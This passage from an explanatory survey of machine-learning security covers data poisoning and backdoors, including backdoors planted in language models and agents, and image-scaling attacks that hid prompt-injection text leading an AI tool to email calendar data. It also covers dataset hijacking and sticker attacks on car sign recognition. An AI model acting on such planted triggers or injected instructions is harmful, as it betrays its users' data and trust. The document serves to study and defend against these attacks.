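By July, in the conference version of the study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had combined several agents and raised the share of defences broken to 37 per cent for real defences and 87 per cent for simplified ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model they name, broke 30 per cent of the real defences and 79 per cent of the simplified ones.

These results qualify the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but they don't refute it. Earlier researchers had already broken some of the defences in the set. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a success in their test isn't a definitive break, since they may have run a defence with poor settings. But the scores date from mid-2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then, so a repeat would probably produce higher scores.

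The attacks were also cheap. In the first version, each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the language model. At that price, designers can run an agent against their own defence before publishing it, and attackers can run one against any defence whose code is public.

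## 2017–2026: Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Training is hard to secure because nobody can tell what a model learned from its data by reading its weights. If a road-sign recogniser learns something harmful from 50 of its million training photographs, the effect is spread over millions of weights, none of which looks wrong on its own. An accuracy test reveals the fault only if one of the test pictures triggers it.

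In training, a model learns to use any pattern that predicts the label, even a sticker on a stop sign. An attacker who can supply some of the training examples can therefore change the model's behavior without tampering with the program.

### How a model learns a backdoor

An attacker can take some photographs of stop signs, paste a small yellow square on each, label them "speed limit" and add them to the training set. The ordinary stop signs keep their correct label. The two groups differ only in the square and the label, so the model can fit both by learning to classify stop signs with the square as speed limit signs.

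A simplified recogniser shows how this happens. It has an internal value that is 1 if the picture contains the square and 0 if it doesn't. It multiplies this value by a weight, w, and adds the result to the speed-limit score. At first w is 0, and every stop sign gives "stop" a lead of 3 over "speed limit", or a probability of about 95 per cent. Each poisoned picture increases w during training, while pictures without the square have no effect on it because the value it multiplies is 0. When w reaches 6, a stop sign with the square gives "speed limit" a lead of 3, or a probability of about 95 per cent. The scores for stop signs without the square stay the same. The company's test pictures contain no yellow squares, so the model passes the test.

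Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, carried out this attack on a detector for US traffic signs, using a collection of 8,612 photographs. They assumed a powerful attacker, someone the user has paid to train the model, who can change both the data and the training settings. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note:

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed limits |
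|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Some of the backdoors were better hidden than others. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, a drop that a user might have noticed by checking each class separately. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, though the researchers tested only one sign and did not test from a moving car.

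Gu and colleagues then tested whether a backdoor survives retraining for another task. They simulated a user who downloads the US network and adapts it to Swedish signs, keeping the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and retraining the last three from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. The adapted network classified 74.9 per cent of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6 per cent of signs with the yellow square. A network without the backdoor, adapted the same way, scored 72.7 per cent on clean signs and 70.2 per cent on signs with the square.

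The backdoor therefore survived, but in a much weaker form. Before retraining, a US network designed to give any wrong answer had correctly classified only 1.3 per cent of signs with the square. The abstract reports a 25 per cent drop in accuracy after retraining, but that figure comes from a strengthened version of the attack, in which Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. Accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1 per cent, 25 points below the honestly trained network, and accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3 per cent. Those neurons were in layers the user had not retrained, so the experiment doesn't show that a backdoor would survive retraining of the whole network.

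### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who checked the labels would spot this kind of poison, because the pictures clearly show stop signs but are labelled "speed limit". In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed how to poison a model with correctly labelled pictures. Their attack uses no trigger. It makes the model misclassify one particular picture, the target, which the attacker does not have to alter.

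The method is called feature collision. A network's last layer doesn't work on pixels but on features, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the picture. Let f(x) be the features of picture x, t the target, and b an ordinary picture from the class that the attacker wants as the answer. The attacker looks for the picture x that minimises

(distance between f(x) and f(t))² + β × (distance between x and b)²

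The first term makes the features of x match those of the target. The second keeps x looking like b. The number β sets the balance between the two terms.

If the target is a photograph of a stop sign and b is a photograph of a speed-limit sign, the poison looks like a speed-limit sign, and an honest worker will label it as one. But its features are almost the same as those of the stop-sign photograph, which isn't in the training set. When the company trains the last layer, the decision boundary moves to put the poison on the speed-limit side, and the stop sign ends up there too. A person checking labels sees nothing wrong because the poison's label matches the picture.

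Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on a network that told dogs from fish. They trained only the last layer of a ready-made network, using 1,800 clean pictures and one poisoned one. They repeated this for 1,099 different targets, and the network misclassified every target, with a median confidence of 99.6 per cent. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack worked every time partly because the setting was easy. The last layer had more weights (2,048) than pictures to fit (1,801), so it could fit every picture, however odd.

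Shafahi and colleagues found that a single poisoned picture failed when they retrained all the layers of a network. The early layers learned to distinguish the poison from the target, and the poison's features moved back among those of other pictures with the same label. To prevent this, the researchers used about 50 poisoned pictures, each made from a different original with a faint copy of the target blended in at 30 per cent opacity. This made a small network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers judge that people would often miss the faint copy in such small pictures, but say it becomes noticeable at 50 per cent opacity.

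In these experiments, the attacker knew the network's weights and targeted one exact photograph, whereas a car records a sign from many positions. Later researchers removed the need to know the weights. The poison in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) also works on networks the attacker can't inspect, and *MetaPoison* (2020) reports success against networks trained from scratch.

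### How little poison is enough

Poisoning matters more for models that learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, because nobody reviews each one. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models of the same design as OpenAI's CLIP. These models turn a picture into one list of numbers and a caption into another, and training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together. To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's list with the lists for captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

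The attacker adds pictures with a small checkerboard patch to the training data and captions them with descriptions of the target class, for instance basketball. The captions have to vary because, if they were all the same, the model could fit the poisoned examples by changing how it represents that caption instead of learning to respond to the patch.

Poisoning 300 pairs in a training set of 3 million, or 0.01 per cent, made the model assign the attacker's class to about half the pictures with the patch. The patch covered about 0.5 per cent of each picture. Three poisoned pairs were enough to make the model misclassify one chosen photograph about 40 per cent of the time, although there were 1,000 possible classes. Earlier attacks with correct labels had typically needed to poison about 1 per cent of the training data.

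Four years later, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied whether attacking a larger language model takes more poisoned documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

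The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model, which had 600 million weights, and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which had 13 billion.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further on a smaller set of data. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In all three cases, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

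This study is indirect evidence about misclassification. The models write text instead of choosing among classes, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that any user would notice. A road-sign backdoor has to produce one particular wrong answer and work from different distances and angles. In the experiment closest to classification, the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when the request contained a trigger. A hundredfold increase in clean data again made little difference. However, Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack that survives the safety training a commercial model receives.

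A backdoor for a different behaviour can need several times as many poisoned examples as 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden tool call, which is a command to another program. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. These results support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold across the runs.

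Other studies still report the share of training data that was poisoned. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the effectiveness of an attack on object detectors levelled off once more than 0.9 per cent of the training data was poisoned. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that worked poorly on a vision-language model at 1 per cent became reliable at about 5 per cent. These figures can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples determined the result, because both rise together in a dataset of fixed size.

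### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

In May 2025, five months before Souly and colleagues published their results, the NSA recommended in its data security guidance adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. The NSA attributed the advice to the Open Web Application Security Project, a group that publishes security guidance, and limited it to cases with few poisoned examples.

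The simplified recogniser shows why this may not work. Only pictures with the yellow square change the weight w. If the program updates the weights after every picture, using a step size of 0.2, about 130 poisoned pictures raise w from 0 to 6, whether there are 10,000 clean pictures or 10 million. A real network behaves less simply, because it must first learn to detect the square, and clean pictures keep changing the weights it uses to do so.

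The guidance also suggests creating the extra data by making small variations of existing samples. If the company hasn't found the poison, this varies the poisoned pictures along with the clean ones. More clean data can also help the attacker because, according to *SilentCall*, clean examples keep a backdoor hidden when the trigger is absent.

There are still some cases where the advice may hold:

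- **The attacker has very little poison.** When Carlini and Terzis used 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong in training sets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, it held up to about a million pictures and then weakened. Their attack on single photographs suggests the same. Fifteen poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded 20 per cent of the time, half as often as three among 3 million. Carlini and Terzis say the larger set wasn't much harder to poison, but the attacker used five times as much poison and did worse.
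- **The clean data comes after the poison.** When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. After poisoning at the pretraining stage, further clean training weakened the backdoor only slowly.
- **The clean data contradicts the backdoor.** To undo the switch to German, they trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these were enough to cut the attack's success to below 30 per cent.

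The last two results also suggest that the guidance is too pessimistic in ruling out this remedy for a model that has already been trained. For the road-sign recogniser, contradictory data might be correctly labelled images of stop signs with various stickers, but the company would have to guess roughly what the trigger looks like.

### Defences during training

Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A defender at inference doesn't have this advantage. Three defences against poisoning use this opportunity before or during training, but all of them need an honest trainer, so they don't help a user who has outsourced training to the attacker.

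**Outlier removal** deletes examples that look unlike the rest of their class, on the assumption that poisoned examples are unusual and clean ones aren't. It easily finds a stop sign labelled "speed limit". A feature-collision picture is harder to find because it looks normal, although its features may reveal it if the defender uses a network similar to the attacker's.

Real data also contains many oddities, such as signs covered in snow. A filter that finds all 300 poisoned pictures among 3 million but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones would delete about 30,000 clean pictures, probably including many rare signs. Methods that reject examples for lowering the model's accuracy, like the one Nelson and colleagues tried on spam filters, miss backdoors because a well-made backdoor hardly affects accuracy.

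*RPP* (2026) offers a guarantee for detecting poisoned samples, but only if the trigger is large enough, whereas randomised smoothing covers only small changes. The paper reports that attacks with smaller triggers are less successful at the same poisoning rate. It argues that no defence is necessary when the success rate is below 50 per cent, but a backdoor that caused a stop sign to be misclassified 40 per cent of the time would still be dangerous.

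**Ensembles trained on separate subsets** limit how many models each poisoned picture can affect. The company splits the data into, say, 1,000 parts, trains one model on each and lets them vote. A picture's content determines which part it goes into, so adding one picture affects only one model. If 700 models vote "stop" and 200 vote "speed limit", the lead is 500. Each poisoned picture can switch at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", reducing the lead by 2, so 249 poisoned pictures cannot change the answer.

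However, each model learns from only a thousandth of the data, so it is less accurate. The guarantee also disappears if there are many more poisoned pictures than models. The NSA guidance also recommends combining several distinct models, because poison may affect only some of them, but it doesn't specify that they need separate data. Models trained on the same poisoned set may all learn the same backdoor.

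**Differential privacy** limits the influence of any single training example. The training program caps how much each example can contribute to the gradient and adds random noise. This guarantees that, for a privacy budget b, adding one example makes any outcome of training at most e^b times as likely, and adding k examples makes it at most e^(k × b) times as likely.

This limit is useful for one poisoned picture but weak for many. With b = 1 and 250 poisoned examples, the factor has 109 digits, so the guarantee is useless. Lowering b to 0.01 reduces the factor to about 12, but requires so much noise that the model is usually much less accurate. These are worst-case limits, and the noise may protect the model better in practice. The NSA guidance lists differential privacy only as a way to protect confidential data, and mentions the same trade-off with accuracy.

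### Finding and removing a backdoor afterwards

A company that downloads a finished model often has no access to the training data and has to examine the model itself. **Trigger reconstruction**, the idea behind Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest patch for each class that makes the model assign almost any picture to that class. If most classes need a patch of about 80 pixels but "speed limit" needs only 9, the model probably has a backdoor, and the small patch gives a rough idea of the trigger.

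This assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern and that one class stands out, but attackers can avoid both. One of the triggers in *CIS-BA* is a person holding an umbrella overhead, which isn't a fixed pattern of pixels. The attack in *IU* (2026) uses an imperceptible trigger and targets many classes at once, and the detection methods tested in the paper performed poorly against it.

The company can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it, by training the model further on clean pictures (fine-tuning) or by deleting neurons that clean pictures hardly use (pruning). *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that fine-tuning always works if it goes on long enough, because it eventually amounts to retraining the model. People download models to avoid that expense, so the paper tests fine-tuning for only five passes through the data and stops pruning once accuracy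 on clean pictures drops by more than 5 per cent. In *IU*, fine-tuning and two related methods mostly reduced the attack's success by less than 5 per cent.

Another approach leaves the backdoor in the model and removes the trigger from each incoming picture. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents a method called TRIM, which divides a picture into regions, replaces them with generated content to find which ones cause the wrong answer, and cleans only those. TRIM doesn't need the model's weights, training data or any clean samples. Its designers report that it reduced the attack success rate to as low as 1.16 per cent, with accuracy on clean pictures as high as 87.87 per cent.

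Those are the best results from the designers' own tests, and the figures for *IU* also come from the people who built the attack. Many defences against altered inputs did well until someone designed an attack specifically for them. An attacker who expects TRIM could, for example, look for a trigger that can't be removed without erasing the sign.

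## 2019–2026: Attacks on data collection and image resizing

Most research on poisoning assumes the attacker has already put bad examples into the training set. In practice, the attacker first has to get them past whoever checks the data. This is easier than it sounds, because the copy a person checks is often not the copy the model learns from. For example, a worker labels a road-sign photograph at full size, and a program shrinks it afterwards. A curator publishes links to pictures, and a year later a company downloads whatever the links then lead to. Wikipedia's volunteers correct a page, but a model may train on a copy saved before the correction.

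### A light square that turns black

Most image classifiers accept pictures of only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so a program has to resize everything else. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies some of the pixels and drops the rest. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) illustrates the weakness with a picture of 4 by 4 pixels that a program reduces to 2 by 2. Suppose the picture is plain light grey, with every pixel at 200, and the program keeps the top-left pixel of each block of four. An attacker sets those four pixels to 0, which is black:

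```
  0  200    0  200
200  200  200  200
  0  200    0  200
200  200  200  200
```

The small picture consists of the four zeros, so it is completely black. The other twelve pixels don't affect it, so the attacker can use them to show whatever they want a person to see. The black dots are obvious in the 16-pixel original. But a program that shrinks a photograph from 1,120 to 224 pixels on each side keeps only one pixel in 25, and changes to so few pixels are much harder to notice.

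Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the attack and extended it to smoother methods, which combine several neighbouring pixels into each new one. The attacker has a source picture S, such as a sheep, and a smaller target picture T, such as a wolf. They look for the change Δ that solves

minimise the ℓ2 size of Δ, while every pixel of scale(S + Δ) stays within 2.55 brightness levels of T

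Resizing only multiplies pixel values by fixed weights and adds them up, so an attacker can use standard optimisation software to alter an image so that it becomes a different picture when resized. In one test, the Chinese company Baidu's online classifier labelled an altered picture of a sheep "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

The altered sheep picture is an adversarial example by the usual definition, because a person would still call it a sheep. But the classifier correctly classifies the resized picture it receives, which shows a wolf. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attack would therefore succeed even if neural networks resisted adversarial examples. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it only changes how the network classifies the picture after resizing.

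The attacker needs to know only the model's input size and resizing method. Xiao and colleagues found both by trial for online services that kept them secret. They considered 100 sizes, two software libraries and three methods, or 600 combinations. Each test picture looked white but contained a hidden zebra, dog, rat and cat, each of which appeared only when the picture was resized with one particular combination. If the service returned the label "zebra", the attacker knew which combination it used. Each picture tested four combinations, so 150 pictures covered all 600, and the test took a few minutes.

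The researchers then hid an image of a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things. Baidu's, Aliyun's and Tencent's services classified all of them as a sheep or goat. Results for Microsoft Azure were less clear-cut.

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the same trick to hide poisoned images from the people who label training data. For the road-sign recogniser, an attacker could supply a photograph that shows an ordinary speed-limit sign at full size and a stop sign with a yellow square after shrinking. The worker correctly labels the full-size photograph "speed limit", but the model trains on the shrunken version and learns the backdoor. Unlike the feature-collision attack, this requires no knowledge of the network.

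### Resizing methods that use every pixel

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to two numbers. One is the reduction factor β, which is 5 for a picture that shrinks from 1,120 to 224 pixels on each side. The other is the width σ of the window of pixels that the program combines into each new pixel. For a square picture, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

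(σ / β)²

In OpenCV and TensorFlow, two popular software libraries, the window was 1 pixel wide for nearest-neighbour scaling, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic, however much the image was shrunk. These methods therefore use at most 4, 16 and 64 per cent of the pixels at β = 5, and at most 1, 4 and 16 per cent at β = 10. An attacker can increase β by supplying a larger picture.

The remedy is to widen the window as the reduction grows. Area scaling does this by averaging all the pixels in each block with equal weight. In the grid above, each block averages (0 + 200 + 200 + 200) / 4 = 150, so the small picture is grey instead of black. With one black pixel in a block of 25, the average is 192, barely darker than the original 200. To get a black result, the attacker has to blacken the whole block, which a person can see.

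Quiring and colleagues tested image-scaling attacks on ImageNet photographs and asked 36 people what they saw in the altered images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most people missed the hidden picture when the image was shrunk by a factor of more than 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, which combine pixels over a wider window, participants always noticed it. The researchers also designed adaptive attacks on area scaling. These always made the model predict the attacker's chosen class, but they typically changed about half the pixels, and the hidden picture was visible every time.

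Area scaling stops the attack but leaves traces of it in the resized picture, so the classifier may still misclassify the original object. A median filter can repair the picture before resizing by replacing each pixel that the resizing program will use with the median of nearby pixels that it won't use. In the tests, this restored the original classification for at least 99.6 per cent of attack pictures and rarely affected unaltered ones. An attacker who knows about the filter has to change roughly half the pixels around each replaced pixel to control the median, and changes to only 20 per cent were visible.

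Few defences in this field, even in their designers' own tests, have withstood adaptive attacks as well as those for image resizing. Quiring and colleagues attribute this to resizing being simple enough to analyse completely, unlike a neural network. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing, which smooths a picture before shrinking it, stopped the attack and reduced performance by only a couple of per cent.

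### Hidden instructions in 2025

Five years later, deployed products were still vulnerable. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes successful attacks on several Google products, including the Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone. It also reports an attack on Genspark, an AI assistant from another company.

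This time the researchers hid text in a picture with large dark areas. They adjusted certain pixels in those areas so that when the picture was shrunk, the background turned red and the letters stayed black. The user saw a dark patch, but the model received readable instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text in the input gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions.

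In the demonstration on the Gemini tool, the instructions in the altered picture made the tool email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker. This worked only because the researchers had connected the tool to Zapier, a service that links apps, using a default configuration that approves all such commands without asking for permission. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its post shows that the attack is possible on these products but not how reliable it is.

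Trail of Bits advises against relying on a safer resizing method, since attackers aren't limited to the three common methods. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the exact picture the model receives, and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. This advice is more cautious than Quiring and colleagues' advice, perhaps because the threat is different. The attacker in their work had to hide a whole photograph from people who were looking for it. A few words in a dark corner may be easier to hide, especially from a user who only glances at the picture.

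Other preprocessing steps may have similar weaknesses. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the abstract of a talk on the same attack, also mentions audio conversion and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

### Buying part of a dataset

Large image datasets are difficult to distribute because of their size and because of copyright and privacy. LAION-5B, a dataset for training models on images and captions, has five billion entries, and the images would take up several hundred terabytes. Its maintainers therefore publish a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves.

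Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can exploit the delay between when a curator lists a dataset's images and when users download them. If the owner of a web domain stops paying the fee, anyone can take over the domain and put new pictures at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because later users download something different from what the curator saw.

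The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains with useful ones. To make a model label a certain photograph "apple", the attacker buys domains that host pictures with "apple" in their captions and puts the photograph at each picture's address.

At prices from July 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a smaller dataset from the same organisation. That is about 40,000 pictures, at roughly 0.15 cents each. With a budget of $1,000, an attacker could have controlled larger shares:

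| Dataset | Release | Pictures | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | At least 15 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | At least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | At least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | At least 5 |
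| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | At least 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it came out, and 0.1 per cent of its pictures were already on expired domains that were for sale. Some domains had expired during the nearly a year its curators took to collect it.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten they first studied. Their server answered every request for a picture with "not found", as if the picture had simply disappeared, and recorded the request. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's pictures on their domains, including some from all six, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for pictures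 in the dataset. This excluded search engines and other crawlers. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (The paper gives the period as six months in one place and twelve in another.)

They tested the poison on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target photographs, they replaced 1,000 pictures that an attacker could have controlled, then trained a CLIP-type model. The model gave the chosen wrong label to six of the ten photographs. In a parallel test, an image generator's safety filter blocked nine of ten harmless pictures. These rates are rough because they come from a single training run, but they show that the attack works with the original captions.

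Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only one domain had both a new owner and visibly different pictures, and it was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found that 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022. They checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious, but a small attack would be easy to miss among so many harmless changes.

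### Editing Wikipedia before the snapshot

An attacker can also poison a site without owning it, if they know when someone will copy it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. Wikipedia supplied more than 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, a language model from Google. It doesn't allow crawlers to collect its live pages for training, so developers use official snapshots. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies the page first, the vandalised text stays in that snapshot permanently.

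At the time of the study, the snapshots of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs each worked through a block of articles in order, at almost the same speed every time. An attacker could therefore estimate when the next snapshot would reach an article:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the article − start of the last snapshot)

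If the last Wikipedia snapshot reached an article 7 hours and 20 minutes after the snapshot started, the next one will probably take about as long to reach it. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published each snapshot's start time live. The researchers worked out when past snapshots had copied an article by checking which edits from the public history they included. They estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of when the article is copied.

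The researchers studied 18 months of existing Wikipedia edits, without making any themselves, and measured how long volunteers had taken to undo the bad ones. About 32 per cent of these reversals took more than an hour. Combining the two measurements, they estimated that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

The 6.5 per cent figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds, which is about one in fifteen. Someone who altered 1,000 articles could expect about 65 of the changes to get through, if Wikipedia didn't stop them first. One person couldn't rewrite 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, because they would have to edit every article and the site would block them long before they finished. The estimate is conservative about the timing and allows only one attempt per article, but the researchers chose the best moment for the edits with hindsight.

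Smaller Wikipedias were often easier to poison because their snapshots are shorter and more predictable. Of the 35 other languages the researchers studied, 22 had a higher rate than English. The median was 8.2 per cent and the highest 25.3 per cent.

### What a hash proves

A curator can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture along with its link. The download program hashes each file it receives and discards any file whose hash doesn't match the published one. An attacker who buys the domain later can't produce a different picture with the same hash.

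But a matching hash only proves that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, not that the original image was free of tampering or that its caption was correct. If an attacker posts a picture of a sheep that becomes a wolf when shrunk, and a curator later adds it to a dataset, the dataset will contain a valid hash for it and every user will receive the attacker's image.

A hash can reveal that a picture was replaced only if it was computed from the picture and the download program checks it. LAION-5B already came with hashes, but they were computed from the text of the link and caption, so they would still match if someone replaced the picture. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, had hashes of the pictures, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

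After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets began to include image hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, a program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

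Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. They also acknowledged a good reason not to enforce them, because websites often change files harmlessly, for example by recompressing pictures, cropping them or uploading sharper versions. The picture looks the same to a person, but the changed file no longer matches its hash.

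Conceptual Captions 3M had 3.3 million pictures in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. A user who enforced the hash check would lose 1.8 million available pictures, most or all of them probably harmless, leaving a third of the original dataset. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional for this reason.

A perceptual hash is more tolerant because it stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. But an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its hash matches that of the original, much as they would alter a picture to mislead a classifier. A company that needs both security and the full dataset would have to keep the original files, which brings back the costs and legal problems that led maintainers to publish links instead.

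### Random order, delays and agreement among sites

Hashes don't help with Wikipedia snapshots, because the vandalised page was on Wikipedia when the program copied it. Carlini and colleagues instead suggest two changes to the timing, one of which is for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so an edit made at a random time would have about a 10 per cent chance (2.5 in 24) of being live when the article is copied. This assumes that the attacker can't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

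Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Volunteers undo about 50 per cent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the delay would cut vandalism in the snapshot by 80 per cent. Neither change would stop an attacker who picks rarely visited articles or makes edits that look reasonable. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

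Pages from the wider web are harder to protect. Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies much of the web, has no trusted version to compare a new page with and no volunteers to correct it. A large change to a page since the last crawl isn't good evidence of an attack, because honest owners often make large changes too.

One defence is to accept a picture and caption only if they appear together on many different websites, so that an attacker has to control many sites instead of one. Carlini and colleagues mentioned this idea but didn't test it. An attacker could still buy cheap expired domains to supply the extra sites, and legitimate sites may copy a poisoned picture from each other. The rule would also exclude pictures that appear in only one place, which may include the rare road signs that the recogniser most needs in its training data.

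A record of where a picture came from and how it was changed is useful even when no check can establish that the picture is trustworthy. The NSA guidance recommends that companies store each permanently resized or cropped picture as a new entry, with a note of what changed. The company can then compare the small version with the original, which would reveal whether resizing had turned a sheep into a wolf. If a program resizes pictures only temporarily during training, no small version is saved for comparison. If the company discovers a poisoned picture, it can also use the record to find everything else that came from the same domain and retrain the model without any of it.

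## 2019–2026: Tests on commercial systems and the methods attackers use

Commercial products such as cars and spam filters surround the model with other software, so an attack that fools the model can fail against the product. A mail service, for example, may block a sender before any model processes the message. In 2019, researchers began testing such attacks on commercially available cars.

### Stickers on the road and tape on a sign

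In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese internet company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. Autopilot uses a neural network to find lane markings in camera images and keeps the car between them. The researchers first tried to make the network miss a real lane line, which took so many marks on the road that a driver would have noticed them. Creating a false line took only three small stickers on the road surface. The network detected the false line, and Autopilot steered the car towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that the attack was not a realistic concern, because a driver can take over at any time.

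The security company McAfee reported a simpler attack in February 2020, in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*. Its researchers used a short strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. The Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85. When a tester switched on the cruise control, the car began to accelerate towards that speed. A newer version of the camera read the sign correctly. Mobileye objected that a person might also read the taped sign as 85, which would mean it was not an adversarial example by the usual definition.

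*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) made the stronger claim that speed-limit signs altered without access to the model consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. But none of these tests could establish how many other cars had the same weakness.

### Four cars and 30 combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars of different brands from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which result belongs to which car. They used printed stickers to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars, following three published attacks that had transferred between research models. One was Robust Physical Perturbations, the method used to make the stop-sign stickers of 2017.

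The researchers didn't have the cars' models, so they optimised the stickers against two public object detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars. None of the three attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them from the papers with advice from the original researchers. On research models, two of the rebuilt attacks came within about three percentage points of the published success rates, and the third did better than the original.

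Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations, and the researchers drove past the sign three times for each:

| Car | Sign | Stickers that hid the sign | Car still stored the sign after it disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
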